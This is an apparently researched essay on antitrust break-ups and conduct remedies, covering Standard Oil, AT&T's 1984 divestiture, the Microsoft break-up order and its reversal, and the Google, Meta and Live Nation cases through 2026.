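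Lamoreaux (2019) argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that Americans have always worried about the political and economic dangers of big companies as well as about high prices. This is a reason to doubt that prices and output are the right test of a break-up. The 1911 decree had a mixed result by that broader standard. It ended one board's legal control over most of the oil industry, but it left John D. Rockefeller, whom many Americans feared, three times as rich.

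Crandall's skepticism extends to conduct remedies. Crandall and Elzinga (2016) studied ten prominent cases in which courts had used them. In some cases the remedies produced only legal and compliance costs, and in others they probably left consumers worse off.

### Long-distance calls after 1984

AT&T lost half of its share of the long-distance business within 13 years of the break-up. Crandall gives these percentages of the long-distance carriers' revenue:

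| | 1984 | 1989 | 1994 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 90.1 | 67.5 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| MCI | 4.5 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 19.4 |
| Sprint | 2.7 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| All others | 2.6 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |

Rosenblum, the AT&T vice-president, said in 1995 that long-distance prices had fallen 66 percent after inflation in the decade since the break-up. Nine companies offered service across all or nearly all of the country, and customers changed carriers 27 million times in 1994. AT&T had an obvious interest in showing it faced strong competition, but the FCC also found in October 1995 that the company no longer had market power in domestic long-distance service.

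Some of the fall in long-distance prices would have happened anyway. After the break-up, the FCC moved part of the subsidy for local service from long-distance rates to a fixed monthly charge on telephone lines, so long-distance calls became cheaper but customers paid some of the difference through the monthly charge. Fiber-optic cable also reduced the cost of carrying a call. By 1995 the carriers had built four nationwide fiber networks with more capacity than they needed. Competition probably made them build faster, so the effects of technology and the break-up are hard to separate.

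Crandall accepts that competition grew much faster after 1984 than under the FCC's earlier rules, but he credits the equal-access rule rather than the break-up. He argues that the FCC could have ordered equal access ten years earlier without breaking up AT&T. No other country had separated its long-distance and local companies. Canada, for instance, opened its long-distance market in 1992 by requiring equal access, without a break-up.

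The objection is good, but it assumes a regulator willing and able to impose the rule. Crandall himself writes that the FCC had lost control of the process by the mid-1970s, tried to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service, and ought to have been a defendant alongside AT&T. In the United States, equal access came from the same settlement that broke up AT&T. Separate ownership also gave the local companies much less reason to favor AT&T. Canada's regulators could draw on eight years of American experience.

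The break-up also needed far more supervision than supporters of structural remedies might expect. In its first eight years, the regional companies filed about 35 to 40 requests a year for exceptions to the limits on their business. By 1993, the average pending request was about four years old. The limits became harder to apply as technology changed. Greene had allowed the regional companies to carry calls only within their own areas, but an Internet customer might connect to a computer across the street and then to one across the country.

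The equipment business provides clearer evidence that ownership mattered, because equal access for long-distance carriers doesn't explain why a local company would change its equipment supplier. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites research showing that the Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Foreign manufacturers also gained, and the United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988.

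### Invention after 1956, 1984 and 1911

Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and many people feared that a break-up would ruin it. The 1956 settlement had already tried a milder way of spreading the lab's inventions. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge but could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations in later patents to measure how much new work built on Bell's inventions over the next five years, and found an increase in fields outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, the free patents were less useful because a newcomer still had to sell to Bell's local companies or connect to their wires.

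Watzinger and Schnitzer studied the 1984 break-up by dividing American patents into narrow categories. They treated a category as related to telecommunications if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared these 232 categories with 6,144 others in the same 75 broader fields. In digital transmission, for example, error detection counted as related to telecommunications but cryptography did not.

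Patenting by American inventors followed almost the same course in Bell's patent categories and the comparison group until the 1982 settlement. From then until 1990, it was 19 percent higher in Bell's categories than expected from the comparison group, or about 1,065 extra patents a year, equal to 2.6 percent of all American patents. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 percent, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and about 63 percent of it came from companies that already held patents.

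The Bell companies themselves filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. Bell Laboratories seems to have dropped mostly minor work. Before the break-up, AT&T had sometimes held back its best ideas. One of its researchers developed an answering machine in 1934, but the company kept it secret because it feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded.

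The estimate for Bell's own patents is less reliable than the estimate for the whole field. Watzinger and Schnitzer predicted what an undivided Bell would have patented by combining the patent records of other companies, with IBM given 49 percent of the weight. If IBM invented more after 1982 because its own antitrust case was over, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

Changes in patent law might also explain the general increase. Software became easier to patent in 1981, and Congress created a special appeals court for patents in 1982. Watzinger and Schnitzer removed software and data patents and still found an increase of 16 percent. Research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also rose, from about 4 percent of sales to 6 percent in 1983, so the companies were doing more than just filing more patents.

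Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that the break-up achieved more than further regulation could have. Their patent figures can't quite prove this, because they reflect the combined effect of three changes. The 1982 settlement divided the company, required equal access and let AT&T into the computer business. Crandall could still argue that most of the benefit came from equal access.

Watzinger and Schnitzer apply a similar method to Standard Oil and find 14.9 percent more patenting in oil-related categories after 1911. That estimate is much less reliable. The patent records of the time rarely name the companies involved, so they identified oil technologies from patents of 1931 to 1940. Fields with many oil patents in the 1930s may simply be the ones that grew most as cars spread. They also date the government's suit to 1909 instead of 1906, so their baseline year of 1908 falls during the litigation.

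### How the pieces merged again

AT&T was the first to divide itself further, announcing in September 1995 that it would separate its equipment business, including most of Bell Laboratories, from its telephone service. Its leaders had accepted the 1982 settlement largely to keep these businesses together, but Rosenblum explained that for AT&T "bigger and more integrated is not necessarily better". The regional companies bought much of the equipment, and they did not like buying it from a company they were now preparing to compete with in long-distance service.

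The Telecommunications Act of 1996 canceled the 1982 decree and ended Greene's supervision of the industry. It replaced the ban on long-distance service with a test that each regional company had to pass one state at a time. To pass, a company had to satisfy regulators that it had opened its local network to competitors. After nearly five years, only two companies had passed, Verizon in New York and SBC in Texas.

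The regional companies had begun buying each other by then. SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought its former parent, AT&T, for about $16 billion and took the AT&T name. It bought BellSouth a year later. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX and became Verizon, which bought MCI. Three companies then held the territories of the original seven.

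The oil companies took much longer to recombine. BP bought Standard of Ohio in 1987 and merged with the former Standard of Indiana in 1998. Exxon, formerly Standard of New Jersey, merged with Mobil, formerly Standard of New York, in 1999.

Exxon's merger with Mobil suggests that the break-up of Standard Oil did eventually create competition, although critics sometimes cite these mergers as proof that the break-ups were pointless. The FTC approved the merger only after the companies agreed to sell more than 2,400 gas stations and a California refinery, because they were competing for the same drivers in several parts of the country. In 1917 the commission had complained that Standard's successors did not compete at all. The merged company was huge, but its share of American refining was far smaller than the old trust's.

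SBC's purchase of AT&T is more worrying, since it again put local wires and a national long-distance business under one owner. By 2005, though, many people could make calls on a cell phone or through a cable company, and Verizon was a rival of similar size. Local wires therefore gave their owner much less power than they had when MCI could not complete a call without them. The new AT&T also bought its equipment from outside manufacturers.

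The mergers show that a break-up lasts only as long as officials enforce it. Companies may merge to save money or to escape competition, but they will claim it is to save money either way. The 1982 decree barred AT&T from buying back its local companies, but Congress canceled the decree, and federal officials then allowed one of those companies to buy AT&T.

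## The Microsoft break-up order and its reversal, 1998 to 2004

On June 7, 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to divide itself into two companies. CNNMoney's *Judge orders Microsoft split* (2000) reported that this would be the largest court-initiated split since AT&T's. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the order, and by September 2001 the Justice Department had stopped asking for a break-up.

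### Why Windows was hard to challenge

Microsoft's Windows was an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, screen and printer and lets other programs run. It had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on computers with Intel-compatible chips, and more than 80 percent when Apple's computers were included.

An operating system also gives programmers ready-made routines, called application programming interfaces or APIs. Windows had thousands, including one that drew a box on the screen so that programmers didn't have to write their own code for it. Every operating system has different APIs, so adapting a Windows program to run on another system takes time and money.

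Programmers preferred to write for the system with the most users, and users preferred the system with the most programs, so even a better operating system would have struggled to attract either if it lacked the other. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained this "applications barrier to entry" in its 2001 ruling on the case.

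Microsoft replied that nobody needs 70,000 programs. The judges agreed with Jackson that buyers still had good reason to want the larger choice. Buyers didn't know what they might want to do with a computer in two years, and they wanted to be sure that new versions of their favorite programs would keep appearing. Microsoft also said it had once faced the same problem as any newcomer. But when it started, no competitor had nearly as many users and programs as Windows later had.

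None of this was illegal. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit accepted that Windows may have won its lead fairly. The government challenged how Microsoft had kept that lead.

### What Microsoft did to Netscape and Java

Netscape's Navigator was the leading web browser in the mid-1990s. It ran on several operating systems and had its own APIs. If programmers wrote for Navigator instead of Windows, their programs would run on any computer that had Navigator, and a customer could choose an operating system on price and quality alone. Java, a set of programming tools from Sun Microsystems, also offered a way to write programs that didn't depend on Windows, and Netscape had agreed to distribute it with every copy of Navigator.

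Neither product was close to replacing Windows. Jackson found that such software would take several years to have any effect on Windows prices. But Microsoft's lawyer told the appeals court that by mid-1995 a company like Netscape could be a "potentially lethal competitor".

Navigator needed many users before programmers would write software for it. The two cheap ways to reach users were for computer manufacturers to install the browser at the factory and for Internet access companies to include it in the software they sent to subscribers. Microsoft blocked most distribution through both. Its Windows licenses barred manufacturers from removing the icon for its own browser, Internet Explorer, or changing what customers saw when they first switched on the computer. Manufacturers were reluctant to add a second browser because confused beginners would call their help lines. Hewlett-Packard told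 Microsoft in 1997 that it would have preferred another supplier if there had been one.

Microsoft also made exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access companies in North America. The most important, America Online (AOL), got a place on the Windows desktop in return for agreeing not to promote other browsers and to supply them to no more than 15 percent of its subscribers. Apple, which many people doubted would survive, needed Microsoft Office because 90 percent of Macintosh users who had office software used it. In June 1997 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the end of Office for the Macintosh. Within a month Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser.

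In Windows 98, Microsoft took Internet Explorer off the list of programs that a user could remove. It also put browser code into the same files as essential Windows code, so anyone who deleted the browser would cripple the computer.

Microsoft deceived Java programmers by giving them tools that produced programs for Windows only, while letting them believe the programs would run anywhere. One internal document listed the goal "Kill cross-platform Java". Gates also offered to withhold support from a technology made by Intel's competitor AMD if Intel would back off from its Java work, and in 1997 Intel gave in.

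### From complaint to break-up order

The Justice Department had already tried a conduct remedy. It sued Microsoft in July 1994 over its licensing terms and settled for a consent decree. Three years later it accused the company of violating the decree by making manufacturers take Internet Explorer with Windows 95, but the D.C. Circuit sided with Microsoft in June 1998. On May 18, before that ruling, the department and a group of states had filed new complaints based on the Sherman Act rather than the decree.

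Jackson moved the case quickly. He limited each side to 12 main witnesses, took their direct testimony in writing, and opened the trial on October 19, 1998, five months after the complaint. AT&T's trial had taken more than six years to begin. After 76 days in court, Jackson announced his findings of fact in November 1999. He then sent the two sides to a mediator, Judge Richard Posner, whose settlement talks failed after nearly four months. On April 3, 2000, Jackson ruled that Microsoft had violated the Sherman Act.

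The government proposed a break-up on April 28. Microsoft asked for a full trial on the remedy and more time to gather evidence. Jackson held a single hearing in May and then signed the government's plan almost unchanged.

One of the new companies would have owned Windows and Microsoft's other operating systems, and the other everything else, including Office, Internet Explorer and the Internet services. Computerworld (2000) reported that senior executives could not hold shares or a board seat in the company they did not join. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed order also barred certain "covered" shareholders from owning stock in both companies. Rockefeller had kept a quarter of every Standard Oil company in 1911, and this provision would have stopped Gates from doing the same.

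The order also included conduct rules. Microsoft would have to share technical information about Windows with outside programmers, stop making exclusive deals, and offer a version of Windows without its browser.

The government hoped that separate owners would have different interests. The Office company could sell its programs for competing operating systems, which would weaken the applications barrier. The Windows company would have no reason to favor one browser over another. But the split would not have created two competing versions of Windows, and many economists thought it would raise prices.

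To see why, suppose that everyone who buys Windows also buys Office, that the number of buyers, in millions, is 100 minus the combined price in dollars, and that an extra copy costs nothing to make. A company that owns both products earns the most by charging $50 for the pair, and it sells 50 million. If two companies own them, each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its own price, and each ends up charging about $33. The pair then costs about $67, only 33 million people buy it, and the two companies together earn less than the single company did.

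Buchanan (2001), in *Making Microsoft Play Nice*, accepted this theory but pointed out that it doesn't show how large the effect would be. He also thought the effect might not last, because new competitors could appear once the Office company stopped protecting Windows. The order therefore risked higher prices at first for a chance of real competition later. Jackson had heard almost no testimony about how likely either outcome was.

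### Why the order never took effect

According to a Microsoft filing, the company had four months to submit a break-up plan and a year from its approval to complete the split. But Jackson suspended the break-up until the appeals were over. His conduct rules were due to start after 90 days, according to E-Commerce Times' *Microsoft Files Appeal After Delay Tactic Fails*.

Microsoft wanted the conduct rules suspended too. In its request for a stay, Microsoft (2000) warned of "far-reaching and irreversible consequences". That concern was reasonable for a break-up at least, since a company that has divided its programmers and shares can't easily reunite them if it wins on appeal.

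The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Statement Concerning Expedited Appeal in the Government's Case Against Microsoft* (2000) asked for immediate review by the Supreme Court under the Expediting Act, the 1903 law that had sped up the Standard Oil case. Direct review would have bypassed the D.C. Circuit, which had ruled for Microsoft two years earlier. Jackson agreed to send the case to the Supreme Court but suspended his whole judgment, including the conduct rules due to take effect on September 5, according to Computerworld's *Judge Kicks Microsoft Case to Supreme Court* (2000). The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, and the case went back to the D.C. Circuit with all of Jackson's restrictions on Microsoft still suspended.

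### What the appeals court decided

Seven judges of the D.C. Circuit heard two days of argument in February 2001 and ruled unanimously on June 28.

| Charge | Judge Jackson, April 2000 | D.C. Circuit, June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the Windows monopoly by illegal means | Violation | Upheld, but for fewer acts |
| Attempting to monopolize web browsers | Violation | Reversed |
| Tying Internet Explorer to Windows | Violation | Sent back for a decision under a different test |
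| Exclusive dealing as a separate offense | No violation | Government did not appeal |

On the main charge, the court set out steps for distinguishing exclusion from hard competition. The government must first show that the company's conduct harmed competition, not merely a competitor. The company can then offer a legitimate reason, such as a better product. If it does, the government must disprove the reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Judges look at the effect of the conduct and consider intent only as a clue to the likely effect. This focus on effect could make the test easier to apply to an AI-controlled company, where it might be unclear whose intent counted.

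Microsoft failed the test mainly because it offered few justifications for its conduct. It admitted that its exclusive deals with internet access companies were meant to keep programmers focused on Windows. It also claimed that its copyright let it license Windows on any terms it liked. The court rejected that argument, comparing it to the claim that people can't be liable for how they use their own baseball bats.

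But Microsoft won on several points. The judges saw nothing illegal in giving Internet Explorer away or in making a version of Java that ran faster on Windows. They also accepted Microsoft's technical reasons for sometimes opening Internet Explorer when the user had chosen a different browser, because the government had not rebutted them.

The charge of attempting to monopolize browsers failed because the government had never properly defined a browser market or shown that newcomers would find it hard to enter. Based on the government's evidence, the court thought people might be no more reluctant to switch browsers than brands of cereal.

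The tying charge was more difficult. Tying means requiring customers who want one product to take another as well, and Jackson had applied a rule that makes some ties automatically illegal. The appeals court worried that this rule would discourage useful combinations, such as adding a spell checker to a word processor. It told the lower court to use the rule of reason instead if the government wanted to pursue the charge.

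The court then gave three separate reasons for throwing out the break-up order:

- **Jackson held no hearing on disputed facts.** Microsoft had named 23 witnesses who would challenge the plan. They included Robert Crandall, the critic of earlier break-ups, and another economist who expected the price of Windows to triple. Jackson thought that predictions were unreliable and that cross-examination would not improve them. The appeals court answered that a prediction is still a question of fact, and that a company has a right to contest it.
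- **Jackson barely explained the remedy.** He gave it four paragraphs. He wrote that Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing, had not changed its ways and had proved untrustworthy, and that the government had won and so deserved some say in the remedy. He did not explain how a split would end the monopoly or prevent a new one.
- **Most of his rulings on liability had not survived.** He had designed the remedy for three violations, and the appeals court had upheld only one. It could not assume that he would have ordered a break-up for that one alone.

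The court also punished Jackson for talking to reporters. He had been giving secret interviews since September 1999, two months before he announced his findings, on condition that reporters publish nothing until he issued his final judgment. One reporter taped ten hours of them. Jackson compared Microsoft's claims of innocence to those of gang members he had sentenced for murder. He explained the break-up with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention. The judges found no evidence of actual bias, but thought any reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. They removed him from the case and gave this apparent bias as another reason for canceling the break-up order, but left his findings of fact in place.

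Olavsrud (2001), in *DOJ Calls Off Microsoft Break-Up Effort*, attributed the reversal to Jackson's misconduct, but the order would have been overturned even without it. Jackson's haste did more damage, because he lost the remedy by refusing to take a few more weeks or months for a hearing, even though his short trial had already saved years.

### The causation test

Microsoft also made an argument that has mattered more in later cases, that nobody had proved its illegal acts were the reason Windows was still dominant. Navigator and Java, it said, might have failed anyway. Jackson himself had found too little evidence to conclude that the two products would already have brought real competition if Microsoft had left them alone.

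In deciding whether Microsoft was liable, the court was willing to infer that its conduct had helped preserve its monopoly. The government had to show only that suppressing young competitors is the kind of conduct that can help a monopolist keep its power, and that Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time. The judges called this test "rather edentulous", meaning toothless, but they had good reason to use it, because monopolists would attack their competitors earlier if the government had to reconstruct a market that never existed.

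The court required stronger evidence of causation to order a break-up. It quoted a legal treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp that calls for "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Without that, a judge should forbid the conduct and leave the company whole, because a break-up is meant to restore competition that the company destroyed. If Windows would have dominated anyway, there was no lost competition to restore, and customers might bear the burden of a painful reorganization without benefiting from it.

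When a monopolist eliminates a competitor, the best evidence of whether that competitor would have succeeded disappears too. Suppose ten newcomers appear over the years, each with a 10 percent chance of ending a monopoly, and the monopolist illegally crushes them all. The chance that at least one would have succeeded is about 65 percent, so the monopoly probably survived because of the illegal conduct. But if the government sues over any one newcomer, the company can truthfully answer that this one would probably have failed.

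The court recognized this problem when it discussed liability but didn't solve it for remedies. It also never explained how much clearer the connection had to be, though judges still use the test, as in the Google search case.

The court also raised a more practical obstacle. Most companies that judges had divided were formed by mergers, so they still had recognizable parts, as Standard Oil did. Microsoft claimed to have grown as one organization, with a single headquarters, sales force and research group, so a split might have forced it to duplicate every department.

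Even so, the ruling didn't forbid a break-up. The judges repeated the Supreme Court's description of divestiture as "the most important of antitrust remedies" and left the decision to a new trial judge. The government could have asked for a proper hearing and sought a break-up again.

### The government gives up

George W. Bush had become president in January 2001, while the appeal was pending. His new antitrust chief, Charles James, called the June ruling a "very significant victory", according to CNNfn's *Court vacates MSFT ruling* (2001). On September 6, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a break-up and would drop the tying claim. It said that pursuing the tying claim would only prolong the case and delay relief for consumers.

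The change of president probably made the decision easier. Under the previous president, the department had called for immediate Supreme Court review in June 2000. The law had also become much less favorable. To win a break-up, the department would have had to prove a connection that Jackson had found too little evidence for, and then defend the result before the court that had just reversed him.

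The states' behavior suggests that the law mattered at least as much as the election. Nine states and the District of Columbia later refused to join the federal settlement. They did not answer to the White House, and some of their attorneys general were eager to challenge Microsoft's newest products. Yet the remedy they proposed in December 2001 did not include a break-up either. This isn't conclusive, because they may have thought a break-up was hopeless without federal support.

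There is also some evidence that federal officials had never been fully committed to a break-up. James Goodale, a technology lawyer quoted by CNNfn, said that the Justice Department had agreed before the appeal to let Microsoft settle by sharing parts of its source code, and that the states had blocked the deal. He did not say how he knew. If he was right, the break-up order resulted partly from a failed negotiation. Jackson had also told reporters in February 2000 that he was uncomfortable with restructuring the company and doubted he was competent to do it.

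The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ordered settlement talks in September 2001. By November 6 the department and nine states, including New York and Ohio, had agreed to a consent decree. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004) reports that the proposed decree drew more than 32,000 public comments, compared with about 600 on the AT&T settlement. Kollar-Kotelly approved the decree in November 2002, after insisting on the power to enforce it on her own initiative.

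The other states continued the case. They wanted Microsoft to publish Internet Explorer's source code for anyone to use, and to auction the right to adapt Office for other operating systems. The auction could have achieved part of what the break-up was for, since Office would have made a competing system much more attractive. Kollar-Kotelly gave the states the hearing that Jackson had refused Microsoft. It took 32 days in the spring of 2002, but the states got little from it because her judgment in their case closely followed the federal settlement.

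The rules required Microsoft to disclose more technical information and to let manufacturers and users hide its browser and similar programs. They did not require Microsoft to remove the browser's code from Windows, which the states had requested. Kollar-Kotelly thought nobody had offered a workable way to separate the two, and software companies had testified that their own products would suffer if Microsoft tried.

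Massachusetts was the only state to appeal. Two trade associations also challenged the federal settlement, with Robert Bork, a conservative scholar best known for arguing that antitrust enforcement had gone too far, as their lawyer. The D.C. Circuit rejected all their objections on June 30, 2004. The states had continued the case for almost three years after the Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up, but they could not get a stronger remedy without the department.

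### The European decision

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law independently of the US government, had also been investigating Microsoft since Sun complained in 1998. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million, ordered it to sell a version of Windows without its media player, and required it to give competitors the information they needed to connect their server software to Windows.

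The American Justice Department publicly criticized the European Commission's decision, but Microsoft's settlement at home did not protect it abroad. Microsoft could hardly abandon the European market, which gave the Commission power over it. The Commission used that power to impose conduct remedies and did not try to break up the company. Few customers wanted the version of Windows without a media player, which cost the same as the ordinary one. The order to disclose server information mattered more, but Microsoft resisted it for years and paid more than €1 billion in further fines.

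### Did the lawsuit itself restrain Microsoft?

Some defenders of the American case argue that it succeeded without a break-up. In their view, years of litigation made Microsoft cautious, which gave Google room to grow. Google was new in 1998, and within a few years most of its users reached it through Internet Explorer on Windows, so Microsoft could have made Google harder to reach.

There is some evidence that Microsoft became more cautious. In July 2001, two weeks after the appeals court ruled and before any judge had ordered it to, Microsoft let computer manufacturers hide Internet Explorer in its next version of Windows. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and made Microsoft miss its chance to lead in mobile phone software. But he had an interest in blaming the government for a business failure, and he was talking about phones rather than search.

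Microsoft's earlier behavior suggests the opposite. It signed dozens of its illegal agreements with software companies between the fall of 1997 and the spring of 1998, when it was already bound by a consent decree and the Justice Department was accusing it of contempt. In 2001, while the break-up order was under appeal, it was planning to build instant messaging and media features into Windows XP, much as it had done with the browser. According to Buchanan, Gates had boasted that earlier agreements with the government had not stopped Microsoft from doing as it pleased.

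Google also had advantages that Netscape lacked. It didn't need programmers to write for it or manufacturers to install it, because anyone with a browser could type its address. Microsoft set Internet Explorer to send searches typed in the address bar to its own search service, but many people went to Google anyway. Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology until about 2005, which suggests it had underestimated the business.

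The claim that the lawsuit alone made the difference is therefore too strong, because Microsoft was also under a decree with enforceable rules from late 2002 and a European order from 2004. It is as hard to prove that the case helped Google as it was to prove that Netscape could have succeeded. The lawsuit probably made Microsoft more careful about open threats once the courts had found them illegal, but that was too late for Netscape. AOL, which had bought Netscape in 1999, settled its own suit against Microsoft for $750 million in May 2003 and shut down most of Netscape's browser work that July.

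## Google, Meta and Live Nation, 2020 to 2026

After the Microsoft settlement, the federal government did not try to break up another company of that size for nearly 20 years. Then, between October 2020 and May 2024, it filed six large monopoly cases, two against Google and one each against Meta, Amazon, Apple and Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. By late November 2026, judges had declined to break up Google or Meta. A jury had found against Live Nation, but the Justice Department had already settled with the company, and only the states were still asking for a break-up.

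### Google search and the AI companies

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general search and in text advertisements alongside search results. It did so through contracts paying Apple, Mozilla and phone companies to make its search engine the default, the one a browser or phone uses unless the owner picks another. Apple alone received billions of dollars a year. Few people change a default, so the contracts kept competitors from getting a large share of searches and the data that a search engine needs to improve.

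The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and later its Android phone software if the other remedies failed. He refused both requests in September 2025. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, he found that Chrome lacked the significant causal connection to the search monopoly that the Microsoft ruling requires. The department also had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale. Mehta expected that separating Chrome, a free product Google had built itself, would be messy, slow and risky for its users.

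AI companies also influenced Mehta's decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, two years after the government sued, and by the 2025 remedy hearing many people were asking it questions they would once have typed into Google. Mehta thought AI companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any search company had had in years, so he was reluctant to reorganize a market that was already changing. But he worried that Google would use the same kind of contracts to win in AI, so his ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini assistant, and AI companies can qualify for some of the data that Google must share.

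Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, argues that events since then have been the opposite of what Mehta expected. Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, reported that several of Google's competitors and a group of academics made a similar argument to the appeals court in August 2026. They called the remedies "relatively modest" and said Google could still dominate both search and AI. Google's strength in AI could come from better products as easily as from its hold on search, so it doesn't prove them right.

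The remedies don't change Google's ownership. Google has to share search data with competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems. It can't sign exclusive contracts for search, but it can still pay Apple to be the default. Mehta was reluctant to ban those payments because Apple, Mozilla and others would have lost the money. The payments gave the companies with the most leverage over Google a good reason not to use it.

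These rules took effect on February 3, 2026, but Google did not have to hand over any data at first. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that the court's five-member technical committee had not yet settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. At a hearing on October 30, Mehta said the delays concerned him, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026). Almost nine months had passed since the rules took effect, and the judgment lasts only six years.

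Google is appealing both the finding of liability and the remedies. It told the D.C. Circuit that Apple chose its search engine because it was the best, and that nobody had shown Apple would have picked a competitor without the contracts. Microsoft made much the same argument about Netscape and lost on liability. Google also wants the court to exclude AI companies from the data sharing, arguing that their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers. The government wants a stronger remedy and in July asked the court to consider banning the default payments altogether, according to Perlman's *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (2026). The judges will hear arguments in January 2027, the same month as the Meta appeal, as Perlman reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

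### Meta and the question of when to measure a monopoly

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014, and regulators did not object to either purchase. In December 2020 the FTC sued the company, which later renamed itself Meta, to make it sell both. The FTC claimed that Facebook had bought them because they were growing into competitors.

A Meta break-up looked easier than the ones the government wanted from Google. A judge would have had an obvious place to divide the company, and the FTC was challenging the purchases themselves. But the court never reached the question of a break-up, because in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly.

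The dispute was mostly about how to define Meta's market. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It counted Snapchat as the main competitor and left out TikTok and YouTube, where people mostly watch videos by strangers. Boasberg thought this description no longer fit Facebook and Instagram, whose users now also spent most of their time on recommended videos. When an outage or a ban took away one of these apps, people moved to the others. Once he counted TikTok as a competitor, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

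Meta has since given the appeals court figures that support him. Friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's news feed and 5 percent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Meta chooses what its feeds show, and it probably copied TikTok because TikTok was taking its users' time, which is how a company behaves when it has competition. A skeptic could say instead that Meta redesigned its feeds to get out of the market the FTC had accused it of monopolizing.

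The FTC's appeal focuses on timing. The agency argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Suppose a company has 80 percent of a market when the complaint is filed and 45 percent at trial five years later. A court could still find it liable under the FTC's rule but not under Boasberg's, so Boasberg's rule gives defendants a strong reason to delay trial.

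Boasberg's rule has a sound purpose, though. The FTC wanted a court order about the future, and breaking up a company that can no longer raise prices or exclude rivals might do harm without restoring competition. Mehta faced a similar problem in the search case. He decided liability on the old facts and considered the new competitors only when choosing the remedy. That compromise would have been sensible here too, although Meta would probably still have kept Instagram.

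The FTC sued Meta in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, continued the case under Joe Biden, and went to trial in Trump's second term. It then appealed instead of letting the case end, so lack of political will does not explain the loss. Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* quotes the head of the FTC's competition bureau accusing Meta of staying on top by "buying its most significant competitive threats".

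### How Google sells advertising space

The second Google case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, for example, a program called an ad server selects the advertisement at the top. It may use one that the newspaper sold directly to a local car dealer, or request bids from an ad exchange, which holds an auction among advertisers while the page loads.

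Google owns the leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and the leading exchange, AdX, which keeps 20 percent of the price of each advertisement. AdX receives bids from the many businesses that buy advertising through Google's AdWords tool, and competing exchanges had no equal source of bids.

Google tied the two products together. A newspaper could get real-time bids from AdX only if it used DFP, so switching to another ad server meant losing some of its best customers. Few publishers could afford that, even if a competing ad server offered better software at a lower price.

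Because publishers could not leave DFP, Google could use it to favor AdX. A policy called First Look let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could bid. Another, Last Look, showed AdX the best competing offer before it made its own. Suppose another exchange offers $2.00 for a space and an advertiser on AdX would pay $3.00. AdX can win with $2.01, and the publisher never learns that the advertiser would have paid more. Some publishers responded by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, but Google then banned this through its Unified Pricing Rules.

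The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and illegally tied its products in them. Her ruling was harsher than Mehta's in one respect that matters for a break-up, because she found that Google had illegally acquired its advertising monopolies as well as kept them, while he had found only that it illegally kept its search monopoly.

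### Why Brinkema refused the sale

The department asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that DFP uses to pick a winner. If those measures failed, it wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP too. She refused in a two-page order on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her 106-page explanation two weeks later. She called structural remedies "neither realistic nor needed".

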